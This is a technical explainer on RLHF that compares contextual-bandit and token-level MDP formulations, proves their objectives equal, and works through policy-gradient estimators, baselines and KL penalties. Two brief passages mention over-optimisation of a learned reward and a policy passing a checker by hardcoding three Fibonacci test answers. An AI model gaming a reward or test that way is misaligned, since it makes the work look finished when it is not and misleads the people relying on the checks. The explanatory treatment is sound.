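# Contextual-bandit and token-level MDP formulations of RLHF

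## Background: fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. A language model is a neural network that, given any text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers first pretrain it to predict text from the internet, and the pretrained model mostly continues its input as a web page would. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gave the right name, then went on to a governor, a senator, an executive order and a deadline in gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which the research institute Ai2 had put through RLHF and related training, gave the name and the dates of office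 in two sentences and stopped.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A designer usually writes the reward function by hand, but nobody knows how to write one for "a good answer", so RLHF learns the reward from people's judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Early successes came in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons of short clips of behaviour to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Work on language models followed from 2019.

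When researchers applied the method to text instead of robots, it was unclear what should count as an action. A language model generates its answer token by token, but in standard RLHF the reward arrives once, for the finished answer. One can treat the whole answer as a single action, which makes the task a contextual bandit, or treat each token as an action in a sequence, which makes it a Markov decision process. Both formulations are common, sometimes within the same algorithm.

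### The three stages of RLHF

Most later work starts from the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes it in detail. OpenAI later said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model answers questions instead of continuing them, but it has only learned to imitate the demonstrations, which don't show which of two passable answers is better.

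That information comes from the reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). To get training data for it, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, a ranking of nine contains 36. For each pair, with y_w the response that the labeller preferred and y_l the other one, training minimises

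$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores thus stands for the odds that a labeller will prefer one response to the other: a gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means about 73 per cent. Only gaps enter the formula, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues picked one by shifting all scores until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

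Reward models only roughly approximate human judgement. Those trained by Ouyang and colleagues predicted the preferred response 72.4 per cent of the time for labellers whose judgements were used in training and 69.6 per cent of the time for other labellers. Both figures are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another, about 73 per cent.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage, and it needs prompts but no further human labels (InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts). The language model generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is now the policy, written π: π(y | x) is the probability that it generates response y to prompt x. Training maximises

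$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

where D is the collection of prompts and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of some earlier model. In InstructGPT, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) and most descriptions of the method, this is the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning, which is also where π starts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

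$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. The objective is the expected reward minus β times this divergence.

The penalty is included because the reward model has learned only from ordinary responses. A policy trained hard to raise its score can drift towards text unlike anything the labellers compared, where a high score is weak evidence of quality. The score then keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term, weighted by γ, that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining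 text, because RLHF alone had lowered GPT-3's results on some public benchmarks. This γ is unrelated to the discount factor, for which the reinforcement-learning literature uses the same letter.

The recipe worked well, and the field followed it. Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred the outputs of the InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the large GPT-3. RLHF is now one of several stages of training that developers apply after pretraining, and Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of such training.

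### Two kinds of decision problem

Lambert introduces the general vocabulary with a thermostat that keeps a room at 70°F. The *state* is the room's current temperature. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *transition* is the resulting change in temperature, which rises if the heater is on and falls if it is off, at a rate the thermostat does not control. The *reward* is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that maps a temperature to on or off, or to a probability for each.

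Suppose that the room starts at 65°, that the thermostat keeps the heater on, and that each step adds two degrees. The temperatures are 65, 67, 69 and 71, and the rewards 0, 0, 1 and 1. One such run from start to finish is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end, here 2 from the first step. Designers often value early rewards above late ones by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

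$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the return from the first step falls from 2 to 0.81 + 0.729, or about 1.54. Heating a cold room brings no reward for two steps and is rewarded only afterwards. This delay is the typical difficulty in reinforcement learning, because the right action now may be one whose reward comes later, in a state that the action helped to bring about.

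A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the formal version of this. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution ρ₀ over starting states, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor. The probability of a whole episode is then

$$\Pr(\text{episode}) = \rho_0(s_0)\;\cdot\;\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\; p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\;\cdot\;\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\; p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\;\cdots$$

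so that policy and environment take turns, each contributing one factor per step. The word "Markov" refers to a condition on the states: the next state may depend on the present state and action, but on nothing earlier. Whether the condition holds depends on what one puts into the state. If the room cools faster on some days than on others, the temperature indoors is not enough, and the state has to include the weather. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, is the standard textbook on the general theory.

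The thermostat's problem becomes a *contextual bandit* if each morning it reads the temperature in a house picked at random from a large town, chooses one heater setting, and receives one reward for the comfort of that house at noon. Today's setting has no effect on which house is picked tomorrow or how cold that house is. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and the context is whatever the learner observes before it chooses.

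A contextual bandit has a state (the context), an action, a policy and a reward, but the action does not affect any later state. An MDP with single-step episodes is a contextual bandit, and so is a longer series of decisions in which no choice affects a later context. The return for each decision is therefore a single reward, so there is nothing to discount. The best policy takes the action with the highest expected reward in each context, because accepting a lower reward now cannot lead to a better state later.

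Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", which presents a random customer prompt, takes a response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. Lambert describes standard RLHF the same way because the response does not determine the next prompt. Both descriptions leave open whether the tokens inside the response are also actions, and answering that requires looking at how the response is generated.

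### The probability of a response

A language model has no single output for "the probability of this response". It has next-token probabilities, and the probability of a response is their product. For a response of T tokens y₁, …, y_T,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The last token is normally a special marker that ends the response, so the probability of stopping is also a factor. The factorisation is exact because it follows from the chain rule of probability, which does not assume that tokens are independent.

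Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Software works with the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, partly because the probability of a whole response can be too small for the number formats that machine learning uses. For example, a response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

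The KL penalty also splits into a sum over tokens. Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a response probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference policy gives them 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. The whole response then has probability 0.36 under the policy and 0.16 under the reference, and the logarithm of the ratio is 0.81. The log-ratios of the individual tokens are 0.22, 0 and 0.59, which also sum to 0.81. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 2, the response is worth 2 − 0.081, or about 1.92, after the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues are therefore consistent when they describe a penalty "at each token" in their text and write a single whole-response ratio in their formula.

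### Learning from a score

The remaining piece is how a score changes the model. A *policy-gradient* method samples actions from the current policy, finds out how good each one was, and adjusts the parameters to make the good ones more probable and the bad ones less so. Lambert gives the common shape of all such updates as

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

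Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction to move them to make action a more probable in state s. Ψ is a number that scores how good the action was. The parameters move along the gradient if Ψ is positive and against it if Ψ is negative, and the size of Ψ sets how strongly. The formula doesn't require knowing how the score would change if the response were slightly different, so the score can come from a neural network, a person or an ordinary computer program.

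Raw reward-model scores make a poor Ψ because their zero point is arbitrary. In a small sample, adding 10 to every score would push up the probability of good and bad responses alike. Practical methods therefore compare each response with an estimate of what the policy usually achieves. Four such methods are common, and the descriptions here follow Lambert's. REINFORCE, the simplest, uses the observed return minus a baseline. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each response's baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an extra network to predict the return at each token and limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), introduced by DeepSeek, keeps PPO's limit but drops the extra network, and scores each response against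 the mean and spread of a group of responses to the same prompt.

### When a checker replaces the reward model

The same training procedure can use rewards that don't depend on human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that Lambert and his colleagues coined in their work on Tülu 3, a checking program replaces the reward model. If the task is to sum the primes below 20, the checker extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs unit tests, and some set-ups give partial credit for the share of tests that pass.

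RLHF and RLVR therefore differ in where the score comes from, but in the basic case both still involve one prompt, one response and one score. Lambert finds that many developers of reasoning models (models that generate long chains of working before they answer) have removed the KL penalty, which amounts to setting β to zero. They do this because a checker is less open to over-optimisation than a learned reward model, and because they want the policy to explore further from its starting point. A checker can still be exploited, however. One of Lambert's examples tests a Fibonacci function on three inputs, and a program with those three answers written into it would pass.

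Developers often combine verifiable rewards with rewards from preference models. The published recipe for DeepSeek-R1 runs large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then a final round that uses both kinds of reward.

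## One action or many: the two formulations defined

The InstructGPT paper describes its environment as a bandit but trains with PPO, which assigns a reward and an estimated return to every token. The bandit and token-level descriptions are both correct. Formally defining either one requires specifying what the learner observes, what it can choose, what happens next, what reward it receives and when the episode ends.

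### The whole response as one action

The whole-response formulation is a contextual bandit with four parts, (X, Y, D, r):

- X, the set of contexts, contains every possible prompt.
- Y, the set of actions, contains every complete response up to some maximum length.
- D is the probability distribution from which prompts come.
- r(x, y) is the reward for giving response y to prompt x.

An episode consists of one draw of a prompt from D, one draw of a response from π(· | x), and one reward. The horizon, meaning the number of decisions in an episode, is 1. With a single decision there is no transition function and no discount factor. Leaving the KL penalty aside for the moment, the quantity to maximise is

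$$J_{\text{resp}}(\pi) = \sum_{x} D(x) \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wrote their objective in this form in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, with all token sequences of a fixed length as the set of outputs. Their version of GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and in one group of tasks it continued a book passage by 24 tokens. The bandit in those tasks therefore has 50,257²⁴ actions, or about 10¹¹³. In general, a vocabulary 𝒜 gives |𝒜|^T responses of T tokens. Including shorter responses adds very little, since the responses of exactly T tokens outnumber all the shorter ones together by a factor of about |𝒜|.

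Textbook bandit methods that keep a running average for each arm don't work at that scale, because the learner will only ever try a tiny fraction of the arms. The formulation is usable because the policy is a language model, which can assign a probability to any of the 10¹¹³ responses by multiplying 24 token probabilities.

### Each token as an action

The token-level formulation is a Markov decision process. The definition here follows Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, with a discount factor added:

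- A state is a prefix, s_t = (x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}). The first state is the prompt alone.
- An action is one token from the vocabulary 𝒜, which includes the end marker.
- The transition function appends the chosen token to the prefix. P(s′ | s_t, y_t) is 1 if s′ is s_t followed by y_t, and 0 for every other s′.
- A reward function r_tok(s_t, y_t) gives a number for each token.
- The starting states come from D, the same distribution over prompts as before.
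- The horizon H is the largest number of tokens allowed. An episode ends at the end marker or when the response reaches H tokens.
- The discount factor is γ.

The objective is the expected discounted sum of the token rewards, for a response that turns out to have T tokens:

$$J_{\text{tok}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r_{\text{tok}}(s_t, y_t)\right]$$

In the token-level MDP formulation, generating a response in the 24-token task from *Fine-tuning* is a series of 24 choices among 50,257 tokens, whereas in the contextual-bandit formulation it is a single choice among about 10¹¹³ possible responses.

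This MDP has an unusual transition function, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as "deterministic and known". It is deterministic because the same prefix and the same token always give the same next prefix. It is known because a program can compute the next prefix by appending the token to the current one. A thermostat, by contrast, has to measure how fast the room warms. The Markov condition also holds automatically, since a prefix contains everything that has happened in the episode so far.

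The states therefore also form a tree. The prompt is the root, each prefix branches into |𝒜| longer ones, and only one sequence of choices leads to any given prefix.

Responses differ in length, so theorists pad the short ones to make all episodes equally long. Kaufmann and colleagues describe filling the rest of the episode with end markers. Zhong and colleagues treat a finished response as a state that no further action changes and that yields no further reward. The padding does not change the return.

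### Why the two objectives are equal

If transitions only append the chosen token, γ = 1, and the reward is zero on every token except the last, where it equals r(x, y), then J_tok(π) = J_resp(π) for every policy π.

The condition on transitions settles how probable each episode is. For the token-level MDP, the general formula for an episode's probability reads:

$$\Pr(\text{episode}) = D(x) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, y_t)$$

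Each transition appends the chosen token to the prefix, so every factor P is 1. The probability of an episode is therefore D(x) times the product of the token probabilities, and that product is π(y | x) by the chain rule. Each pair (x, y) determines all the intermediate prefixes, so it corresponds to exactly one episode. Summing over episodes is therefore the same as summing over prompts and responses.

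The condition on rewards settles what each episode earns. All terms of the sum vanish except the last, so the return is γ^{T−1} r(x, y). Setting γ = 1 removes the factor in front. Putting the probability and the return together gives

$$J_{\text{tok}}(\pi) = \sum_{x} D(x) \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) = J_{\text{resp}}(\pi)$$

The argument holds for any policy π, so the two formulations rank all policies in the same order and have the same optimal policies.

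The two formulations allow the same policies, because any distribution over whole responses gives next-token probabilities when conditioned on each prefix. In practice, the same network serves as the policy in both. Zhong and colleagues object that a bandit policy maps a prompt to a distribution over whole responses and so misses the way a language model builds its text. That is a fair remark about the notation, but I would not put much weight on it.

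The reward condition is stricter than the proof needs. With γ = 1, the token rewards only have to add up to r(x, y), however they are spread over the response. The two objectives therefore remain equal with the KL penalty, which splits into one log-ratio per token. The proof does need the other two conditions. A discount factor below 1 would multiply the reward by γ^{T−1}, which shrinks the rewards of long responses, and text from a user or a tool would leave factors in the product that the policy doesn't control.

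Standard RLHF meets all three conditions. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, a time step is one token, the reward model scores only entire summaries, the episode ends at the end marker, and γ is 1. Ziegler and colleagues also set γ to 1 and counted each prompt with its response as one episode. More recently, *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the undiscounted, finite-horizon setting as standard for generating sequences.

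A small example illustrates the equality. There is one prompt, and every response consists of two tokens, each either a or b. At each step, the policy picks either token with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for aa, ab and ba, and 0 for bb.

| Response | Probability | Reward on first token | Reward on second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| ab | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| ba | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
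| bb | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

As a bandit, the problem has four actions, and the expected reward is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 0.75. As an MDP, it has two actions in each of three states: the prompt alone, the prompt followed by a, and the prompt followed by b. The expected reward at the first step is 0. At the second step, the state is prefix a or prefix b with probability 0.5 each. From a, both tokens earn 1, which contributes 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. From b, only the token a earns 1, which contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total is again 0.75.

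Changing the policy changes both figures by the same amount. If the policy picks a as its first token with probability 0.8 and still picks a or b with equal probability as its second, the response bb has probability 0.1, and both calculations give 0.9.

### A Rubik's cube as a bandit

The proof applies to any problem with deterministic transitions, a reward at the end and no discounting, whether or not the actions are words. Many problems meet these conditions, such as a Rubik's cube that a player has 20 turns to solve. The state is the arrangement of the coloured squares, and an action turns one of the six faces by a quarter turn in either direction or by a half turn, which makes 18 actions. The same turn applied to the same arrangement always gives the same result. The reward is 1 if the cube is solved after the last turn and 0 otherwise.

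In the bandit version, the context is the scrambled cube and the single action is a written list of 20 turns, which the player hands over all at once. Someone else carries out the turns and reports a reward of 1 or 0. There are 18²⁰ possible lists, or about 10²⁵, far fewer than the possible 24-token continuations of a book. Any turn-by-turn strategy gives each list a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its turns, and the expected reward is the same in both versions.

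The list loses nothing because a player who knows the starting position and the rules can work out every later position in advance. Looking at the cube halfway through reveals nothing new. (If a second person sometimes turned a face at random, looking would help, and a fixed list would do worse.)

A proof that RLHF can be written as a bandit is weak evidence that RLHF is unusually simple. The same proof covers mazes, sliding-tile puzzles and the Rubik's cube, which hardly anyone would describe solving as a single decision. These problems differ in the structure inside the episode, which the bandit version leaves out.

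That structure includes shared prefixes. In the bandit version of the two-token example, aa and ab are separate arms, and the definition doesn't include the fact that both begin with a. Zhong and colleagues use shared prefixes to argue for the token-level formulation. They consider a learner searching for the best response of H tokens to one prompt, with scores from a strong language model. If the learner receives only one score per response, it has to try all |𝒜|^H responses. If it instead receives the log-probability that the strong model gives each token, it can discard every response that begins with a prefix that is already too improbable, because adding tokens never raises a response's probability. If the best response has probability at least |𝒜|^−ξ, then |𝒜|^(ξ+1) trials are enough, or |𝒜|^H if that is smaller. With two possible tokens, 20 steps and a best response of probability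 one half, that means 4 trials instead of about a million.

The gap comes from the extra scores. If the only reward arrives at the end, a token-level learner gets the same information as a bandit learner, and the worst case is |𝒜|^H for both. The count also assumes that trying one response gives no information about similar ones, but updating a neural network after one response changes the probabilities of many others.

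The bandit formulation also has no intermediate states to restart from. In the token-level MDP, a program can save any prefix, generate ten continuations from it and compare their scores. This takes extra computation but requires no extra information about the environment, since the transitions are known.

Different sequences of turns can bring the cube to the same state, so experience with one of them helps with the others. For example, turning the top face and then the bottom face gives the same arrangement as turning the bottom and then the top. When the state is a text prefix, two responses that differ in their first token never reach the same state, even if all their later words are the same.

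### From machine translation to RLHF

Both framings are older than RLHF for chatbots, and the word "bandit" came in through machine translation. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, studied a system that produces one translation and learns only how good it was, without seeing a correct one. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, extended this to neural networks. In each round, their model received a French sentence, sampled an English translation, got a score for it and updated its parameters. They simulated the feedback by comparing each translation with a human one that the model did not see. For a model first trained on proceedings of the European Parliament, this method raised BLEU, a standard measure of overlap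 with human translations, by 4.08 points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks. They described the earlier work on linear models as reinforcement learning in an MDP with a single state, which is the same as the whole-response formulation.

In these papers, "bandit" means that the learner sees a score only for the output it produced, whatever the length of the episode. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) can therefore use both formulations without contradiction in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. They introduce the task as an extension of contextual bandits, in which the learner tests one of about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word translations from a vocabulary of 50,000. They then write the same task as an MDP whose actions are single words. Its states are the internal vectors that their network computes from the source sentence and the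 words so far, whereas later papers use the prefix itself. The MDP formulation gives the learner no additional feedback. Nguyen et al.'s first attempt, which estimated a value for each possible next word, gave no reasonable results. They attribute this partly to the reward arriving only when the translation was complete.

The OpenAI papers from 2019 onwards, including InstructGPT, kept both levels, with an objective over whole responses and an algorithm that runs over tokens. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, use "action" in both senses. They first define language generation token by token as a *partially observable* MDP, a decision problem in which the policy sees only an observation of the state. The observation is the history of tokens and the action is the next token. A paragraph later, the action is the full sequence, up to and including the end marker. Because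 the discount factor is 1 and nothing follows the response, they conclude that this amounts to "casting the problem as contextual bandits". The reduction justifies that conclusion. Partial observability plays no part in it unless the state includes something the model can't see, such as what the user had in mind.

Kaufmann and colleagues compare the two formulations and treat the MDP as the more general. They see the bandit formulation's main advantage as removing the need to explore how the environment behaves, which permits simpler methods. One such method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. However, this exploration is unnecessary because the transitions are known, which is also true in the token-level formulation. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) accordingly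 places DPO in the bandit setting and then recasts it as a token-level MDP.

Developers usually run PPO, an algorithm for problems with many steps, on a one-step problem, with the learned reward set to zero for every token but the last. By the reduction, PPO still maximises the right quantity. Zhong and colleagues think this use of PPO is a mistake, but their objection is better read as one about sparse rewards, which can make learning slow in any formulation.

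### Comparisons instead of scores

All the definitions so far assume that each response receives a number. Human labellers in RLHF mostly supply comparisons instead, which bandit theory treats as a *dueling bandit*. The learner observes a context, chooses two actions and finds out which one won. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the language-model version, in which the prompt is the context, the learner tries at least two responses and the feedback is a qualitative comparison between them. With more than two responses, the contest is a "multi-duel". Ziegler and colleagues, for example, had labellers pick the best of four continuations, partly because a labeller could then read the prompt once for several judgements.

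The formal definition replaces the reward r(x, y) with the probability that one response is preferred to another. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which this probability is the sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards, as in reward-model training.

In the two-token example, aa beats bb with probability σ(1), about 0.73, while aa and ab are evenly matched. From enough duels, a learner could find that aa, ab and ba have equal rewards, each 1 higher than that of bb, but could not determine the absolute value of any reward.

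Kreutzer and colleagues tried pairwise feedback on translation in 2017, and the hard part was producing a useful second translation to compare with the first. When they sampled every word of it from a reversed distribution, which favours improbable words, the result was neither fluent nor related to the source sentence. So they reversed the distribution at one randomly chosen position and sampled the other words normally.

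The token-level formulation also has a dueling version. Zhong and colleagues replace r(x, y) inside the sigmoid with the sum of the token rewards along the response. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that RLHF usually works this way in robotics and games, where the reward of a clip of behaviour is the sum of its step rewards, and training can divide the credit among the steps in whatever way best fits the comparisons. In standard RLHF for language models, the comparisons are used only to train the reward model, and the reinforcement-learning stage is an ordinary contextual bandit or, equally, a token-level MDP with one reward at the end.

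## The policy gradient under each formulation

The two objectives are equal for every policy, so their gradients are equal too. Computing this gradient exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so in training we estimate it from a few sampled responses. Two estimators can agree on average but differ on every sample. If we ignore the KL penalty, however, the whole-response and token-level estimators in standard RLHF give the same estimate when they use the same response and baseline.

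### From one response to a sum over tokens

Take a single prompt x. The expected reward is the sum over all responses of π_θ(y | x) r(x, y), and only the probabilities depend on the parameters θ. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{y} r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second step uses the fact that the gradient of a logarithm, ∇ log π, equals ∇π / π. This step makes the method practical, because it turns the gradient into an average over responses drawn from the policy, and sampling can estimate an average. REINFORCE draws one response y, subtracts a baseline b(x) from its reward, and uses

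$$\hat g_{\text{resp}} = \big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) recommends this form for RLHF and argues that treating the whole response as one action is more appropriate, since no token before the last receives a true reward.

Since log π(y | x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, each conditional on its prefix s_t, the same estimator is

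$$\hat g_{\text{resp}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

The token-level derivation starts from the policy gradient theorem, which holds for any MDP. In the version that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, each action's gradient term is multiplied by the expected return after taking that action in that state. REINFORCE replaces the expected return with the observed return G_t. With a baseline that may depend on the prefix, the estimator is

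$$\hat g_{\text{tok}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

If γ = 1, only the last token receives a reward, and the baseline depends only on the prompt, then every token has the same return, G_t = r(x, y), and the same baseline, b(x). The two sums are therefore identical term by term on every sample, so they also have the same variance.

### One gradient term per token

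A sum over tokens in the gradient does not mean that a method works at the token level, because every method that trains a language model by gradient descent produces one term per token. Supervised fine-tuning has the same sum, with a weight of 1 on each term. A REINFORCE update is in effect a supervised update on the model's own response, multiplied by r − b, which reverses the update when it is negative.

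In the two-token example from the previous section, both formulations give the same gradient estimate. Suppose the policy has three parameters: one for the first token, one for the second token after a, and one for the second token after b. Each is the input to a sigmoid that gives the probability of choosing a, and all three start at 0, so a and b are equally likely at each step. For the response aa, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first parameter, 0.5 for the second and 0 for the third. With a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0.75, the whole-response estimate is 0.25 times that vector, or (0.125, 0.125, 0). The token-level calculation gives (0.125, 0, 0) for the first token and (0, 0.125, 0) for the second, which add up to the same vector.

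A method is effectively token-level when the weight on the gradient term varies between tokens within a response. PPO qualifies because its critic estimates a separate value for each prefix. Methods without a critic usually don't, because, as Lambert notes, they assign one response-level advantage to every token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) defines text generation as a token-level MDP and gives GRPO's advantage a token index, but the advantage is the same at every index. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye et al., 2026) describes both formulations and writes the same gradient once as a sum over tokens and once with the probability of the whole response. A paper's notation is therefore a poor guide to how its algorithm assigns credit.

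### Why a baseline leaves the mean unchanged

The subtraction of b(x) needs a justification, because it changes every individual estimate. On average its contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b(x) \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so no change of parameters can raise them all, and the expected policy gradient is zero when every response receives the same reward. The proof requires only that the baseline does not depend on the sampled response.

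The same argument works for a single token. Liu and colleagues fix the prefix and sum over possible next tokens, whose probabilities also add up to 1. A baseline at token t may therefore depend on the prefix s_t, but not on y_t or anything that follows.

The effect on variance can be large. In the two-token example, let θ be the parameter for the first token, so that the probability of starting with a is σ(θ), while the second token stays at even odds. Responses that start with a always earn 1 and those that start with b earn 0.5 on average, so the expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5 σ(θ), and its derivative at θ = 0 is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The table compares this exact value with the estimates from single responses.

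| Response | Probability | Reward | Derivative of log-probability | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| ab | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| ba | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| bb | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Mean | | | | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Variance | | | | 0.171875 | 0.03125 |

Both columns average to the true gradient, but the baseline divides the variance by 5.5. Without it, an equally precise estimate would need 5.5 times as many responses. The failed response bb would also have no effect, and ba, which succeeded despite its first token, would move the estimate as far in the wrong direction as aa moves it in the right one. With the baseline, bb has the largest effect.

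The baseline 0.75 is the policy's expected reward, V(x), and no other constant does better in this example. Zhou and colleagues show that the expected reward is the best baseline that depends only on the prompt, provided that the squared length of the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is uncorrelated with the reward. The example satisfies this condition because the derivative is always 0.5 or −0.5, so its square is constant. If the policy chose a first with probability 0.8, the derivatives would be 0.2 and −0.8, and the rarer choice would have both the lower reward and the derivative of larger magnitude. The expected reward would then be 0.9, but the best baseline would be 0.6, which would reduce the variance from 0.046 to 0.032. Zhou and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing to the success of algorithms that use the expected reward as a baseline. That evidence is indirect, though it suggests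 that the expected reward is good enough in practice.

### Penalties that earlier tokens have already incurred

With a KL penalty, the two estimators no longer match exactly, because each token now has its own reward term, −β log(π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)). The whole-response estimator adds all these terms to the reward and weights every token by the total. The token-level estimator weights each token by the return from that token on, which leaves out the terms for earlier tokens.

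The three-token response from the first section has log-ratios of 0.22, 0 and 0.59 and a reward of 2, with β = 0.1. The whole-response estimator gives all three tokens a return of 1.92. The token-level estimator gives 1.92 to the first token and 1.94 to the second and third, because the first token's penalty of 0.02 was fixed before the policy chose the later tokens.

The two estimators still have the same mean. The penalties before token t depend only on the prefix, so adding them back is the same as using a baseline that depends on the prefix, and the single-token version of the proof covers that case. The penalty also depends on θ through the policy's own probabilities, so differentiating it adds a term to the gradient. That term is −β times the average of ∇ log π(y | x), which the same proof shows to be zero, so software can treat the penalty as a constant when computing the gradient.

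The estimators therefore differ in variance, and the difference grows with response length. In a response of 1,000 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.02, the penalties add up to 2 at β = 0.1. The whole-response estimator subtracts all 2 from the return of the last token, which had no influence on the other 999 penalties. Dropping the penalties that a token can't affect should normally lower the variance.

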